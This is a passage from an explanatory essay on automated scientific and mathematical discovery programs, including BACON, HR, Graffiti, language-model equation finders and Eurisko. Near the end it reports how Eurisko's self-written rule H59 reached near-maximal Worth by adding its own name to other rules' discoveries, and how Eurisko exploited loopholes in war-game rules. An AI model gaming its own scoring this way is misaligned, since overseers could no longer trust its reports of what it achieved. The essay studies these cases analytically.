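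Bradshaw and colleagues argued that some important science does go from numbers to a formula without a theory. They call Kepler's third law "pure Baconian induction" because no theory of his time dictated its form. Heeffer disagrees, because Kepler believed that God had built the universe on geometry and musical harmony, and usually began with a proportion and checked it against the observations. Kepler left no account of how he reached this law, so the dispute is hard to settle from history.

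*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment in which Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. So BACON is a reasonable model of how people look for a formula. The other nine people failed, so the task is not trivial.

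But the volunteers had also received only the right two columns. Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law. He thought of it in March 1618, rejected it after a faulty calculation and came back to it in May. Since four of the 14 volunteers got from the columns to the formula, that step was probably not what delayed him so long. The study supports Simon's account of how people search, but it also supports the point Chalmers and his co-authors made about what that search leaves out.

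In the most informative test of BACON, Schaffer rebuilt its core rules and fixed the tolerances before collecting 100 new cases from early issues of the *Physical Review*. In each case a physicist had published a table of two quantities and proposed a formula for them. With a tolerance of 30%, the program proposed the physicist's formula in 33 cases and a different one in about 31. A stricter tolerance of 7.5% cut these numbers to about 18 and 14, so the program proposed fewer formulas, but the share that matched the physicist's rose only a little. Schaffer counted every disagreement as a mistake by the program, which is probably right in most cases.

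He also found that the physicists had used only a handful of different formulas. Trying them all is easy, and an algorithm that did so without search performed as well as a version of BACON limited to simple laws. It was harder to decide whether a good fit was evidence of a real law. Most of the effort on BACON had gone into its search, but its evaluator was the weaker part. These cases were also easier than real research, because a physicist had already picked two quantities worth comparing.

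### Programs that chose their next experiment

Zytkow's FAHRENHEIT, a successor to BACON, used its results to decide what to measure next. Once it had a law, it changed one quantity in larger and larger steps until the law failed, then narrowed down the point of failure. In a simulated experiment with 0.1 kg of water at 30° and 5 kg of mercury, it found that Black's law held only if the mercury started between −18° and 142°. Outside that range the water would freeze or boil. FAHRENHEIT could also set aside a quantity it could not fit into a law and return to it later, which solved the problem of starting with the masses.

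KEKADA, which Deepak Kulkarni and Simon described in 1988, chose experiments by following up surprising results. They modeled it on Hans Krebs's discovery in 1932 of how the liver makes urea, using a historian's reconstruction from Krebs's laboratory notebooks. KEKADA set an expected range for the result of each experiment. If a result fell outside the range, KEKADA made explaining it the next problem and proposed experiments to find its cause and to test whether related substances had the same effect. Krebs's big surprise was that the amino acid ornithine greatly increased the amount of urea that liver tissue made from ammonia. KEKADA followed up this result and reached Krebs's conclusion that the liver uses ornithine to make urea and then regenerates it.

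BACON could not work this way because it made no predictions before it looked at the data. KEKADA could change direction in the middle of a project, so it took over one of the four decisions in a piece of research, the choice of experiment, and part of another, the choice of question. But Kulkarni and Simon supplied the project and the background chemistry that determined what counted as a surprise.

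### Can the score contain the answer?

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a program that searched for equations in motion-tracking data from devices such as pendulums. It evolved formulas by scoring a batch of them, then combining and altering the best. It looked for quantities that stay constant as a system moves, such as its total energy. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program had discovered several laws of mechanics "without any prior knowledge about physics".

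Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined the score. For two measured variables *x* and *y*, it compared dx/dy in the data, meaning how fast *x* changes relative to *y*, with a prediction from the candidate formula *f*. For systems with more than two variables, the published prediction was (δf/δy) / (δf/δx), where

δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy)

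δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx)

Multiplying δf/δy by dy/dt gives (∂f/∂y)(dy/dt) + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dt), and multiplying δf/δx by dx/dt gives the same sum. The ratio of δf/δy to δf/δx is therefore always dx/dy, whatever *f* is. Every formula gets a perfect score, so the score cannot distinguish a law from any other formula.

Since the program did find laws, Hillar and Sommer infer that it used something else, probably ordinary partial derivatives. A formula *f* would then score well if (∂f/∂y) / (∂f/∂x) was close to dx/dy or to −dx/dy. If *x* is a position and *y* its velocity, the condition with the minus sign follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics, and the system's energy satisfies it. With the plus sign, the condition leads to Newton's second law, provided the kinetic energy has its simplest form. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the score already had the physics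 built into it.

Hillar and Sommer reconstructed the code without seeing it, and *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected their comment. But their reconstruction explains why the program found the energy of a double pendulum and not its Lagrangian (kinetic minus potential energy), since a double pendulum's kinetic energy does not have the simple form. They also tried both scores on Schmidt and Lipson's own data for an oscillator. The published score was flat, and the modified one peaked at the right formula.

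Their conclusion is a little too strong for the simplest systems. With only one position and one velocity, the energy condition requires only that *f* stay constant over time, as any search for a conserved quantity would. With several moving parts, the condition has to hold for one position and its velocity on their own. Conserved quantities in general need not meet that condition, so for these systems the score does favor particular physics. BACON's users had shaped the data, whereas here the help was in the evaluator, where readers of the results would be less likely to look for it.

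### Do language models discover equations or remember them?

Language models bring a new difficulty because their training data includes textbooks that contain known laws. *LLM-SR* (2024) introduced a method that uses a language model to propose equations as short programs and improves them by testing them against data. The standard test at the time was a set of 120 physics problems from Richard Feynman's lectures. The method often reached a very low error on its first attempt at these problems, but needed many more rounds on newly written ones. Before seeing any data, the model also assigned much higher probability to the Feynman equations than to the new ones. Both results suggest that the model was reproducing memorized equations.

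*LLM-SRBench* (2025), a set of 239 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, was designed to make recitation harder. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), 111 of the problems are known laws solved for a different variable, so that the answer looks unfamiliar. The other 128 combine known scientific terms with invented but plausible ones, so no textbook contains the full equation.

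This only partly solves the problem. *A-SR* (2026), which presents a newer equation-finding agent, uses LLM-SRBench as its main test but warns that a rearranged law can still have recognizable parts and that the task description can give hints. The agent is also meant to use the model's scientific knowledge. That is reasonable in a research tool, since physicists do the same, but it makes a high score harder to interpret.

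Finding a new equation is much stronger evidence than rediscovering a known one, and Simon and colleagues said in 1981 that their own programs had not done it. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) covers both the rediscovery of a known result and new water-wave amplitudes. A model cannot have memorized a new formula, so a result like this answers the objection that the model is only reciting.

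Success on LLM-SRBench doesn't answer the objection from Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, because each problem comes with a description of the variables, the quantity to explain and a table of numbers, which is very close to what BACON received. When people have chosen the variables, success shows that a program can find the formula connecting them, and a new formula may be valuable however the question arose. Testing whether the program could have chosen the variables itself would require giving it the many irrelevant ones as well.

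## How did HR and Graffiti measure what is interesting?

BACON could stop once an equation fitted its data, but HR and Graffiti, like AM, needed a measure of what was interesting. HR scored each concept with a weighted sum of several measures. Graffiti tested each proposed inequality against the graphs in its database and the inequalities it had already made, and Fajtlowicz picked from the inequalities that remained.

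### How HR built a theory

HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, needed much less to start from than AM. In number theory it often began with three concepts: whole numbers, their divisors and multiplication. It stored each concept as a table. Each row of the divisor table paired a number with one of its divisors, such as (4, 1), (4, 2) and (4, 4).

HR made new tables from old ones with *production rules*. *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) describes seven general rules and three more that rely on numbers having an order. Two of the general rules are enough to get from divisors to primes. "Size" counts the divisors of each number, which gives (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), (4, 3), (5, 2) and so on. "Split" then keeps the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. Other rules negate a concept or combine two concepts.

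HR made conjectures by comparing tables. If a new concept had the same table as an old one, HR conjectured that their definitions were equivalent. In group theory, which studies sets with a kind of multiplication, it found that the elements with *a* × *a* = *a* had the same table as the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged when multiplied by them. HR passed this conjecture to a theorem prover called Otter, which proved it easily. When Otter couldn't prove a conjecture, HR used another program, MACE, to look for a counterexample. If MACE found one, HR added it to its data and recalculated its concepts and measures.

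Whether two tables match depends on how many examples they hold. With only the numbers 1 to 5, the primes and the non-squares are both 2, 3 and 5. HR usually worked with the numbers up to about 15, which removes many false matches but not all.

### The weighted score

HR could often turn one concept into about 20 new ones, and it could also combine any two, so it built on whichever concepts scored best. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, compare HR with four other programs, including AM and Graffiti, and define several measures:

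- *Parsimony* is inversely proportional to the size of a concept's table, so it favors small tables.
- *Novelty* is inversely proportional to the number of times HR has already seen the same way of sorting its objects into groups.
- *Complexity* is inversely proportional to the number of earlier concepts used to build this one, so simple concepts get the higher score despite the name.
- *Applicability* is the share of known objects that a concept applies to.

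*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) lists another of HR's measures, *productivity*, which is the share of all concepts so far that HR built using the concept being scored. A high score leads HR to build on that concept, which can raise its productivity again.

The user set the weights. For example, suppose HR is working with the numbers 1 to 10 and has just formed two concepts, the primes and the even primes, each of which sorts the numbers in a way no earlier concept did. The primes use two earlier concepts, divisors and the count of divisors. The even primes use those two plus the primes and the even numbers.

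| Measure | Primes (2, 3, 5, 7) | Even primes (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Novelty | 1 | 1 |
| Complexity | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Applicability | 4/10 = 0.4 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

With a weight of 0.25 on each measure, the primes score 0.54 and the even primes 0.59, so HR would build on the even primes first. If the user instead puts 0.5 on complexity, 0.2 each on novelty and applicability, and 0.1 on parsimony, the primes score 0.555 and the even primes 0.445. Parsimony and applicability favor different concepts here, and nothing in the mathematics determines how to balance them. Colton and his co-authors note that one program might rate the concept of even primes as interesting because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only example, while another might rate it as dull because it has only one example.

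HR also rated its conjectures. The *surprisingness* of an equivalence was the proportion of concepts that appeared in the construction of one side but not both. If HR built one side from A, B and C and the other from A and D, three of the four concepts appear on only one side, so the score is 0.75. When Otter proved a conjecture, HR used the length of the proof as a rough measure of difficulty. HR then used these ratings to raise or lower the scores of the concepts involved.

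### Refactorable numbers

The team tested HR on the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a collection of about 54,000 sequences that Neil Sloane had built over 35 years. Sloane accepted only infinite sequences that were well defined and interesting. For these tests, the team turned off HR's usual methods for making and proving conjectures. HR instead compared its new sequences with those in the Encyclopedia, and people proved the relationships it found.

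The team's first submission was a sequence they called the refactorable numbers. A number is refactorable if the count of its divisors is one of its divisors. For example, 12 is refactorable because it has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), and 6 divides 12. The number 10 is not refactorable because it has four divisors, and 4 does not divide 10. The sequence begins 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24.

HR conjectured that a refactorable number always leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8, and the team proved this. They also found that every odd refactorable number is a square. A refactorable number's divisor count is itself one of its divisors, and an odd number has only odd divisors, so the count is odd. Divisors come in pairs that multiply to give the number, such as 3 and 5 for 15, so the count is odd only if one divisor pairs with itself, which makes the number a square.

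The team later learned that Kennedy and Cooper had published the same idea in 1990. MathWorld's *Refactorable Number* lists "tau number" as another name. HR missed the earlier work because it had checked only the Encyclopedia. Adam treated known facts about yeast as open questions for the same reason. Still, HR had found the idea independently, and people took it up. By 2000 the Encyclopedia had more than 30 related sequences from various contributors, and in 2002 Zelinsky proved Colton's conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all refactorable.

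### HR's record with the Encyclopedia

By 2000 the Encyclopedia had accepted all 17 of the HR sequences that the team had submitted. The team submitted a sequence only when HR had also found an interesting conjecture about it, which makes this success rate less impressive.

A ten-minute run gives a better idea of HR's typical output. Starting from numbers, divisors and multiplication, HR produced 233 sequences, of which 51 were already in the Encyclopedia. Those 51 included 14 of the 120 sequences that the Encyclopedia labels "core", such as the squares and the primes. Colton and colleagues judged 45 of the 182 new sequences unsuitable and the other 137 worth investigating, though most of the 137 had no known interesting property.

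The 51 rediscoveries are stronger evidence, since other people had already chosen those sequences. But the team had designed the production rules by studying the kinds of concepts mathematicians use, which made such rediscoveries more likely. HR found 40 of the 51 in the first minute, when its concepts were simplest. The team took this as support for limiting complexity, which they had first used to filter HR's output and later used to restrict its search.

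The conjecture the team liked most came from a sequence HR had invented, the numbers whose count of divisors is prime. They asked HR which sequences labeled "nice" in the Encyclopedia were contained in this one. The first answer was the numbers whose divisors have a prime sum. This suggested that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then the count of its divisors is prime too, which the team then proved. The divisors of 9, for example, are 1, 3 and 9, with a sum of 13 and a count of 3. HR found the connection, but in doing so it relied on a label that people had attached to the older sequence.

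### Graffiti's test

The 1980s version of Graffiti generated inequalities of a few simple forms, such as I ≤ J + K, where each letter stands for a numerical property of a graph. It kept those that held for every graph in its database and then deleted the dull ones. Fajtlowicz wrote that more than half of the program consisted of heuristics for deleting true but uninteresting conjectures.

One of Graffiti's heuristics, called beagle, favored inequalities between distantly related properties. It measured distance by counting steps in a family tree of properties. For example, the *degree* of a point is the number of lines that meet there. A graph's lowest and highest degrees are only two steps apart in the tree, so an inequality between them is probably obvious.

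The 1990s version of Graffiti added its best-known filter, the Dalmatian rule. *Dalmatian Acceptance Heuristic*, from the documentation for its present-day descendant TxGraffiti, gives the rule's two requirements. A proposed bound must hold for every known object it applies to, and it must be strictly better than all earlier bounds for at least one of those objects.

Suppose the program is searching for upper limits on a graph's *independence number*, the largest number of points you can pick with no two joined by a line. Its database has a triangle, a star with one point joined to three others, and a ring of five points.

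| Graph | Independence number | Points − 1 | Points − lowest degree | Lines | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Star | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ring | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If "points − 1" comes first, it passes because there is no earlier limit to beat. "Points − lowest degree" passes because it lowers the limit for the triangle and the ring. The number of lines is also a correct limit for all three graphs, but the program rejects it because it is never lower than the best earlier one. "Highest degree" passes because it lowers the ring's limit from 3 to 2.

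That last bound is false in general. In a path of five points, you can pick the two ends and the middle, but no point has a degree above 2. Once somebody adds this path to the database, the bound no longer holds for every graph in it. So the rule guarantees that a conjecture adds something to the earlier ones for the known graphs, but not that it is true.

The word "strictly" also matters. Colton and colleagues print the rule with "less than or equal to", which would let the number of lines pass because it ties with the earlier bounds on the star.

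According to DeLaVina, by 2004 Graffiti's conjectures had inspired about eighty papers and parts of five doctoral theses. Paul Erdős was among the mathematicians who worked on them. No other program of its generation had a comparable effect on mathematics. Colton and his co-authors attribute some of this effect to the form of the conjectures, which give bounds on properties of graphs. Many of these properties take a long time to compute, so a bound is useful even if nobody finds it beautiful.

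Fajtlowicz also selected which of Graffiti's conjectures to send out. He explained that he held many back because he could not estimate their value and did not want to send out too many that were true but trivial. The eighty papers therefore reflect his selection as well as the program's output. DeLaVina later wrote Graffiti.pc, which gives the user more control over how the program combines properties, and Randy Davila wrote TxGraffiti. Graffiti.pc, like Graffiti, leaves the proofs to people.

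### How worthless results pass

A weighted score depends only on what its formulas count. One of HR's inventions was a function that equals 3 for the number 4 and 0 for every other number. It groups the numbers in an unusual way, so it fits the novelty measure, but the team discarded it as too specialized to be interesting. AM's ratings had a different weakness, because 33 of its 43 rules for judging a concept's interest based it on the interest of something else, such as a related concept. One mistaken rating, or one expression of interest from the user, could therefore spread to many other concepts.

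A test against known examples can let false conjectures through when the examples are too few or irrelevant. When HR looked for sequences contained in "numbers with a square number of divisors", it returned 3,605. One of them consisted entirely of primes, which have two divisors and so never qualify. It passed because the Encyclopedia's list of numbers with a square number of divisors ended before the first of those primes, so no listed term contradicted the match. Requiring at least three shared terms cut the results to 390. Graffiti had a similar problem with the conjectures that failed only for two points joined by a line, a graph missing from its database.

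Human choice is also an imperfect check. The Encyclopedia includes some sequences with very few distinct terms for completeness, and HR had to filter them out. People also dismiss things that are interesting, as Lenat did when he wanted AM to abandon the numbers that Ramanujan had studied. But a person, unlike a fixed formula, can reject a useless result for a reason that nobody anticipated.

### Asking a language model

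Researchers who train AI agents in simulated worlds face the same problem. A common approach is to choose tasks by *learning progress*, which is how much the agent's success rate is changing. This avoids impossible tasks, but an agent can make progress on endless trivial variations. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that hand-made formulas for novelty don't solve this, because an agent can satisfy them with results that differ only superficially.

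OMNI uses a language model instead. The prompt describes the environment and lists the tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI then multiplies the chance of picking each "boring" task by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 they treated as impossible. If the agent progressed equally on all 105 possible tasks, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would spend about 14% of training on the interesting ones. OMNI would spend over 99% on them if every label were correct.

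| Way of choosing tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the agent learned one task when tasks were chosen at random, four when they were chosen by learning progress and eight when they were chosen by OMNI. OMNI also did almost as well as a version with perfect labels. The gain in Crafter is large, but the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring. These were repetitions of the interesting tasks or, in further experiments, combinations and rewordings of them. The results show that a language model can recognize near-duplicates, which is easier than choosing between two different ideas. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to tasks that a model writes as code. It compares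 each new task with the most similar ones in its archive before deciding whether the new one is interesting.

### Learning a measure from known mathematics

Tsoukalas and colleagues worked on the same problem as HR in 2025. Their environment, FERMAT, has nine rules for making definitions, four for making conjectures, and an automatic prover. A language model writes short programs that score how interesting a concept is. Each program guides 60-second explorations and gets a point for every item they find that is on a hidden list. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts and statements from a textbook. The language model is given the best programs so far and writes new ones based on them.

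This basic method is called FunSearch. The team's version, EvoAbstract, also extracts useful pieces of the best programs for later programs to reuse. The table shows the average number of listed items found for each of three starting points. The last is a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements.

| Measure | Zero, "next number" and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
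| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Simplicity (HR's complexity measure) | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Best of 64 programs written by GPT-4o without feedback | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

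Searches that started from basic arithmetic found more than twice as many items with the learned measures as with any hand-made one. Most of this gain came from feedback, since even the best of the 64 programs GPT-4o wrote without it did barely better than the simplicity measure. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch from only one of the three starting points, and its results there varied widely between runs.

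The comparison is not entirely fair to HR. The novelty formula published by Tsoukalas and colleagues gives the share of known concepts that have the same examples, so the least novel concepts score highest. If their code used this formula, the poor result for novelty is not evidence against HR's measure. Their parsimony measure also differs from HR's, since it counts a concept's inputs and outputs, while HR's depended on the size of the whole table.

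One of the best learned measures scored the concept of equality too highly. Equality is useful early on, but the program kept building on it and produced many redundant or empty statements. The hidden list is also a limitation, because it rewards a program for finding what a textbook already contains, and a valuable new concept gets no credit unless it leads to a listed one.

### Which measures match what mathematicians choose?

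Some recent systems still use simple rewards. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) pits a conjecturing agent against a skeptical one that controls which data the first can see. The conjecturing agent earns its main reward for a sufficiently provable statement and a little extra for a longer one, although padding also makes a statement longer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) explains why a reward for reaching anything new works in a maze but not in mathematics, where most new statements are dull. It suggests rewarding an agent for getting better at a natural class of problems, such as solving equations. Other systems have a model judge interest. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026), the reviewer is told to grade interest from 1 to 3, where 1 means that few people would care.

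In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested such measures against mathematicians' choices. One source of these choices was Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, whose contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as main results. Gangloff checked how often a measure ranks a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same field, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

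The length of a theorem's proof relative to its statement, which some current systems use as their only measure, was right 68.5% of the time. A combination of features available once a theorem has a proof was right 78.3% of the time. A language model that saw only the statement reached 75.9%, and the two together reached 81.3%. Gangloff also gives counterexamples to the proof-length measure. A routine calculation can need a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

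One set of weights worked for nearly all the ways of singling out theorems in Mathlib, including curated lists and named theorems. Fitting separate weights for each field of mathematics made the predictions slightly worse. These results somewhat support HR's basic idea of a weighted sum, when the weights are learned from people's choices instead of set by hand.

The measures did much worse on close alternatives. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions and generalizations of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. The task was to pick the original from a group of typically six. The language-model judge was right 34% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. The features initially reached 55%, but mostly because some of them used the text before the theorem in its file, which was written to lead up to it. Without that text they reached 33%, and further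 tests suggested that this result came mainly from recognizing how the model writes its variants. A program that generates variations of its own ideas constantly has to choose between such close alternatives.

New definitions, which made up most of what HR and AM had to rate, were also difficult to judge. On Mathlib's definitions, the early features were right 60.9% of the time and the language model 54.9%, though the judges in this study were open models from 2024 and current models may do better. The best guide was how often later work used a definition, which was right 67.7% of the time. That supports HR's productivity measure, but this count isn't available when a program first forms a concept, and Gangloff found that a definition's form did not predict how much people would use it. He suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by what they help to prove.

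## How did Eurisko win its war game, and how did its rules cheat its own scoring?

AM's rules could change the Worth of a concept, and HR's users could change the weights in its score, but only Eurisko's rules could write or delete other rules. Lenat planned Eurisko in 1976 because AM had no way to acquire heuristics for the new fields it opened up, such as number theory. Eurisko designed the winning fleet at a national war-game tournament two years in a row. One of its rules reached almost the highest possible Worth by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries.

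### Rules that work on rules

In AM, only concepts had records with a Worth. Eurisko gave each heuristic the same kind of record, as Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983).

Lenat printed one of these records in a 1982 paper, *The Nature of Heuristics*. The record is for the rule about tests that rarely succeed, which had led AM from equality to numbers. The rule's Worth is 600. Some slots hold its conditions, such as the program having at least ten seconds of processor time to spare. Others hold its actions, which are to put the task of loosening the test on the agenda, lower the test's Worth by 10%, lower the Worth of narrower versions by 50% and raise the Worth of broader versions by 20%. Another slot lists what the rule has produced, with "same length" as a good example and "same first element" as a bad one.

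Rules and mathematical concepts had the same kind of record, so a rule that could change a concept could also change another rule. In Lenat's example, a rule called H12 had often succeeded, so another rule proposed making a broader version of it. H12's condition joined several tests with "and", and Eurisko changed the "and" to "or". The new rule was considered much more often but was relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never to replace "and" with "or" in a condition. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept one of them and a variant of another.

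A rule could produce its own replacement. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat describes a rule that used a great deal of processor time. Eurisko applied the rule to the rule's own record and produced a version that ran only when there was plenty of time. The new version's Worth rose while the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

Lenat stored the main control loop in the same way. The loop chose a topic, then a task within that topic, then a rule to run. Storing it this way helped Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect when a rule ran too slowly or seemed stuck in an endless loop. Lenat originally did this so that the program could improve the loop, but he reports that its changes "always resulted in bugs", partly because of Eurisko's inadequate knowledge of programming.

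### Designing a fleet

In the tournament version of Traveller, a science-fiction game, players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of warships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 parameters, such as armor, agility and fuel, with roughly ten values each. That gives about 10⁵⁰ designs per ship, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. The game's designers had analyzed the game with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix under fixed constraints, and concluded that the best fleet had about 20 enormous ships.

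Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, ranging from "weapon" and "damage" to particular kinds of missile. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko changed the number, size or equipment of the ships, discarded any fleet that broke the rules, and simulated battles between the rest.

After each battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets and turned them into possible design rules, since any of them could have decided the result. It tested these rules against its records of earlier battles. If several rules passed, it designed fleets that each followed one of those rules and broke the others, then had the fleets fight. The changes to the fleets were random at first, but the design rules increasingly guided them.

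This method could find a good rule for the wrong reason. The energy gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 because a ship with enough armor was immune to the gun. Energy guns also could not hit anything at long range, and from this Eurisko derived the rule that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good rule, although range was not the main problem with energy guns.

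By the time Lenat wrote his paper in 1982, Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours of processor time on fleet design. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which is based partly on an interview with Lenat, reports about 10,000 battles. That is consistent with the 1,300 hours, since each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Lenat looked over the results each morning and removed rules he thought were wrong.

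Over these battles, Eurisko gave up agility for armor, large ships for small ones, and huge guns for many small missile weapons. It also found, more generally, that the best choice in this game was almost always *nearly* extreme. Its final fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100, and most of them had an agility of 2, just above the minimum. Seventy-five of the ships were "Eurisko class". *Hobby Pages* (2025), a wargaming blog, points out that each of these weighed 11,100 tonnes, so they were small only compared with other players' ships.

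### The 1981 tournament

Lenat entered the fleet in the national tournament at San Mateo, California, in July 1981. He had never played the game or seen anyone play it. Most of the other fleets had about 20 ships, with little armor and one huge gun each. Lenat gives these approximate figures for a typical battle:

| | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After one exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
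| After two | 70 | 11 |
| After four | 46 | 1 |

Eurisko's fleet lost about 2.6 ships for each one it sank, but it had started with nearly five for each of the opponent's. A huge gun could destroy a ship with one shot, but that removed only about 1% of Eurisko's fleet. In the first exchange, most of the opponent's ships sank one ship each, so Eurisko lost 16% of its fleet, while the opponent lost 25%. A fifth exchange finished off the opponent.

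Some of the fleet's other advantages came from quirks in the rules. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the number of people dropped to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100 and a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough, whereas a ship carrying exactly 99 would have been left with 10. Most of the ships also had a single laser that was almost useless as a weapon but served to absorb damage, because the rules distributed damage unrealistically across a ship's equipment.

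Eurisko discovered the value of a tiny, unarmed lifeboat by accident, when a fleet in one simulated battle lost everything else and the enemy could not hit the boat because it was so agile. Eurisko added such a boat to its fleet design. One of its general rules then prompted a search for something that could destroy the boat, in case an opponent had the same idea. The search produced a ship with no armor, very slow engines, the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous weapon, whose wide beam was easy to aim but glanced off heavy armor. No opponent brought a lifeboat, so this ship was never needed.

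According to Lenat, the second opponent made some calculations and resigned without firing, and later opponents gave up in the first or second exchange. He calls the battle in the table the most common kind in the tournament, but by his account only the first opponent could have fought it to the end. Johnson also uses the table's figures for the first battle.

The finalist had a fleet much like Eurisko's, with heavy armor, low agility and few large guns. Lenat explained that if Eurisko's fleet began to lose, the lifeboat would hold the front line alone while the other ships withdrew for repairs. The battle would then effectively start again, and Lenat could repeat this as often as he needed to. The finalist made some calculations and surrendered.

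A similar but less extreme fleet took second place, which suggests that a player could come close to Eurisko's design without using Eurisko. The lifeboat was the more unusual discovery, and it decided the final without firing or being fired on.

### New rules, new loopholes

Eurisko won again in 1982, although the organizers had banned repairs, which made the lifeboat almost useless. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. Many of Eurisko's specific design rules no longer worked, but more general ones did, including the preference for nearly extreme choices. Most ships in the new fleet were fast and unarmored, the reverse of the year before, and the fleet still had almost no large guns. It also included a ship with heavy weapons and practically no defense, which led the last opponent to resign.

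Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" and accidental interactions between rules, and that little of this would apply to a real navy. He did not think it had discovered anything fundamental about fleets, but he was content because he had set out to win a tournament. He had even expected the game's lack of realism to help, since most players designed fleets by analogy with real ones, while Eurisko had no common sense and therefore few preconceptions.

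Some of its general heuristics were also good for finding loopholes. One of them takes an operation on two things and uses the same thing for both. This turns addition into doubling. When the two things are a fighter and the carrier that brings it to a battle, the result is a fighter that carries itself. Eurisko's version had just enough extra equipment to make the journey and dropped it before fighting. Lenat admits that the program first found this tactic more or less by accident and failed to recognize its value.

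The same heuristic led Lenat to consider using warships as fuel tenders. The rules required each fleet to hold back some tonnage for refueling, and if the tenders were warships, they could change places with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules to stop both tactics. Lenat thought the changes created more loopholes than they closed.

### Did Eurisko sink its own ships?

In a popular version of the story, Eurisko won in 1982 by having its damaged ships sink themselves. Neither Lenat's main account of the tournaments nor Johnson's report mentions this, but Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, a source from the time, lists it among the loopholes in the new rules. A damaged ship would have reduced the agility of the whole fleet, so it fired on itself and sank.

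Lenat does not write that any ship in the winning fleet sank itself, or that the tactic decided any battle. Someone who later compared his stories with the published rules objected online that a ship could fire only at the enemy. So Lenat did report the self-sinking ship in 1983, but the evidence that the tactic won the tournament is weak.

Later accounts also disagree about the fleet. jonoff, a commenter on a discussion site, noticed that Johnson describes slow ships with heavy armor, while a 2009 *New Yorker* article has Lenat describing ships with no defense and no mobility. The 1981 fleet was slow and armored, and the 1982 fleet was fast and unarmored. The *New Yorker* version matches neither and seems to combine the weaknesses of both.

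Lenat also told Johnson that the organizers had asked him not to come back, and had threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time. But in the final version of *EURISKO*, dated October 1982, he was still looking forward to the 1983 contest. The request may have come later, and the only evidence for it is Lenat's own account.

Researchers may be able to check more of this using the recovered code, since seveno4's *EURISKO* runs on a modern version of Lenat's programming system. But the title of White_Flame's page about the discovery has a question mark after "Traveller", so it is less certain that the war game's files also survived.

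### The rule that signed other rules' work

H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote for itself, and its Worth quickly reached 999 out of 1000. Lenat was excited but could not see what was so good about it. After watching it closely, he found that whenever another rule made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

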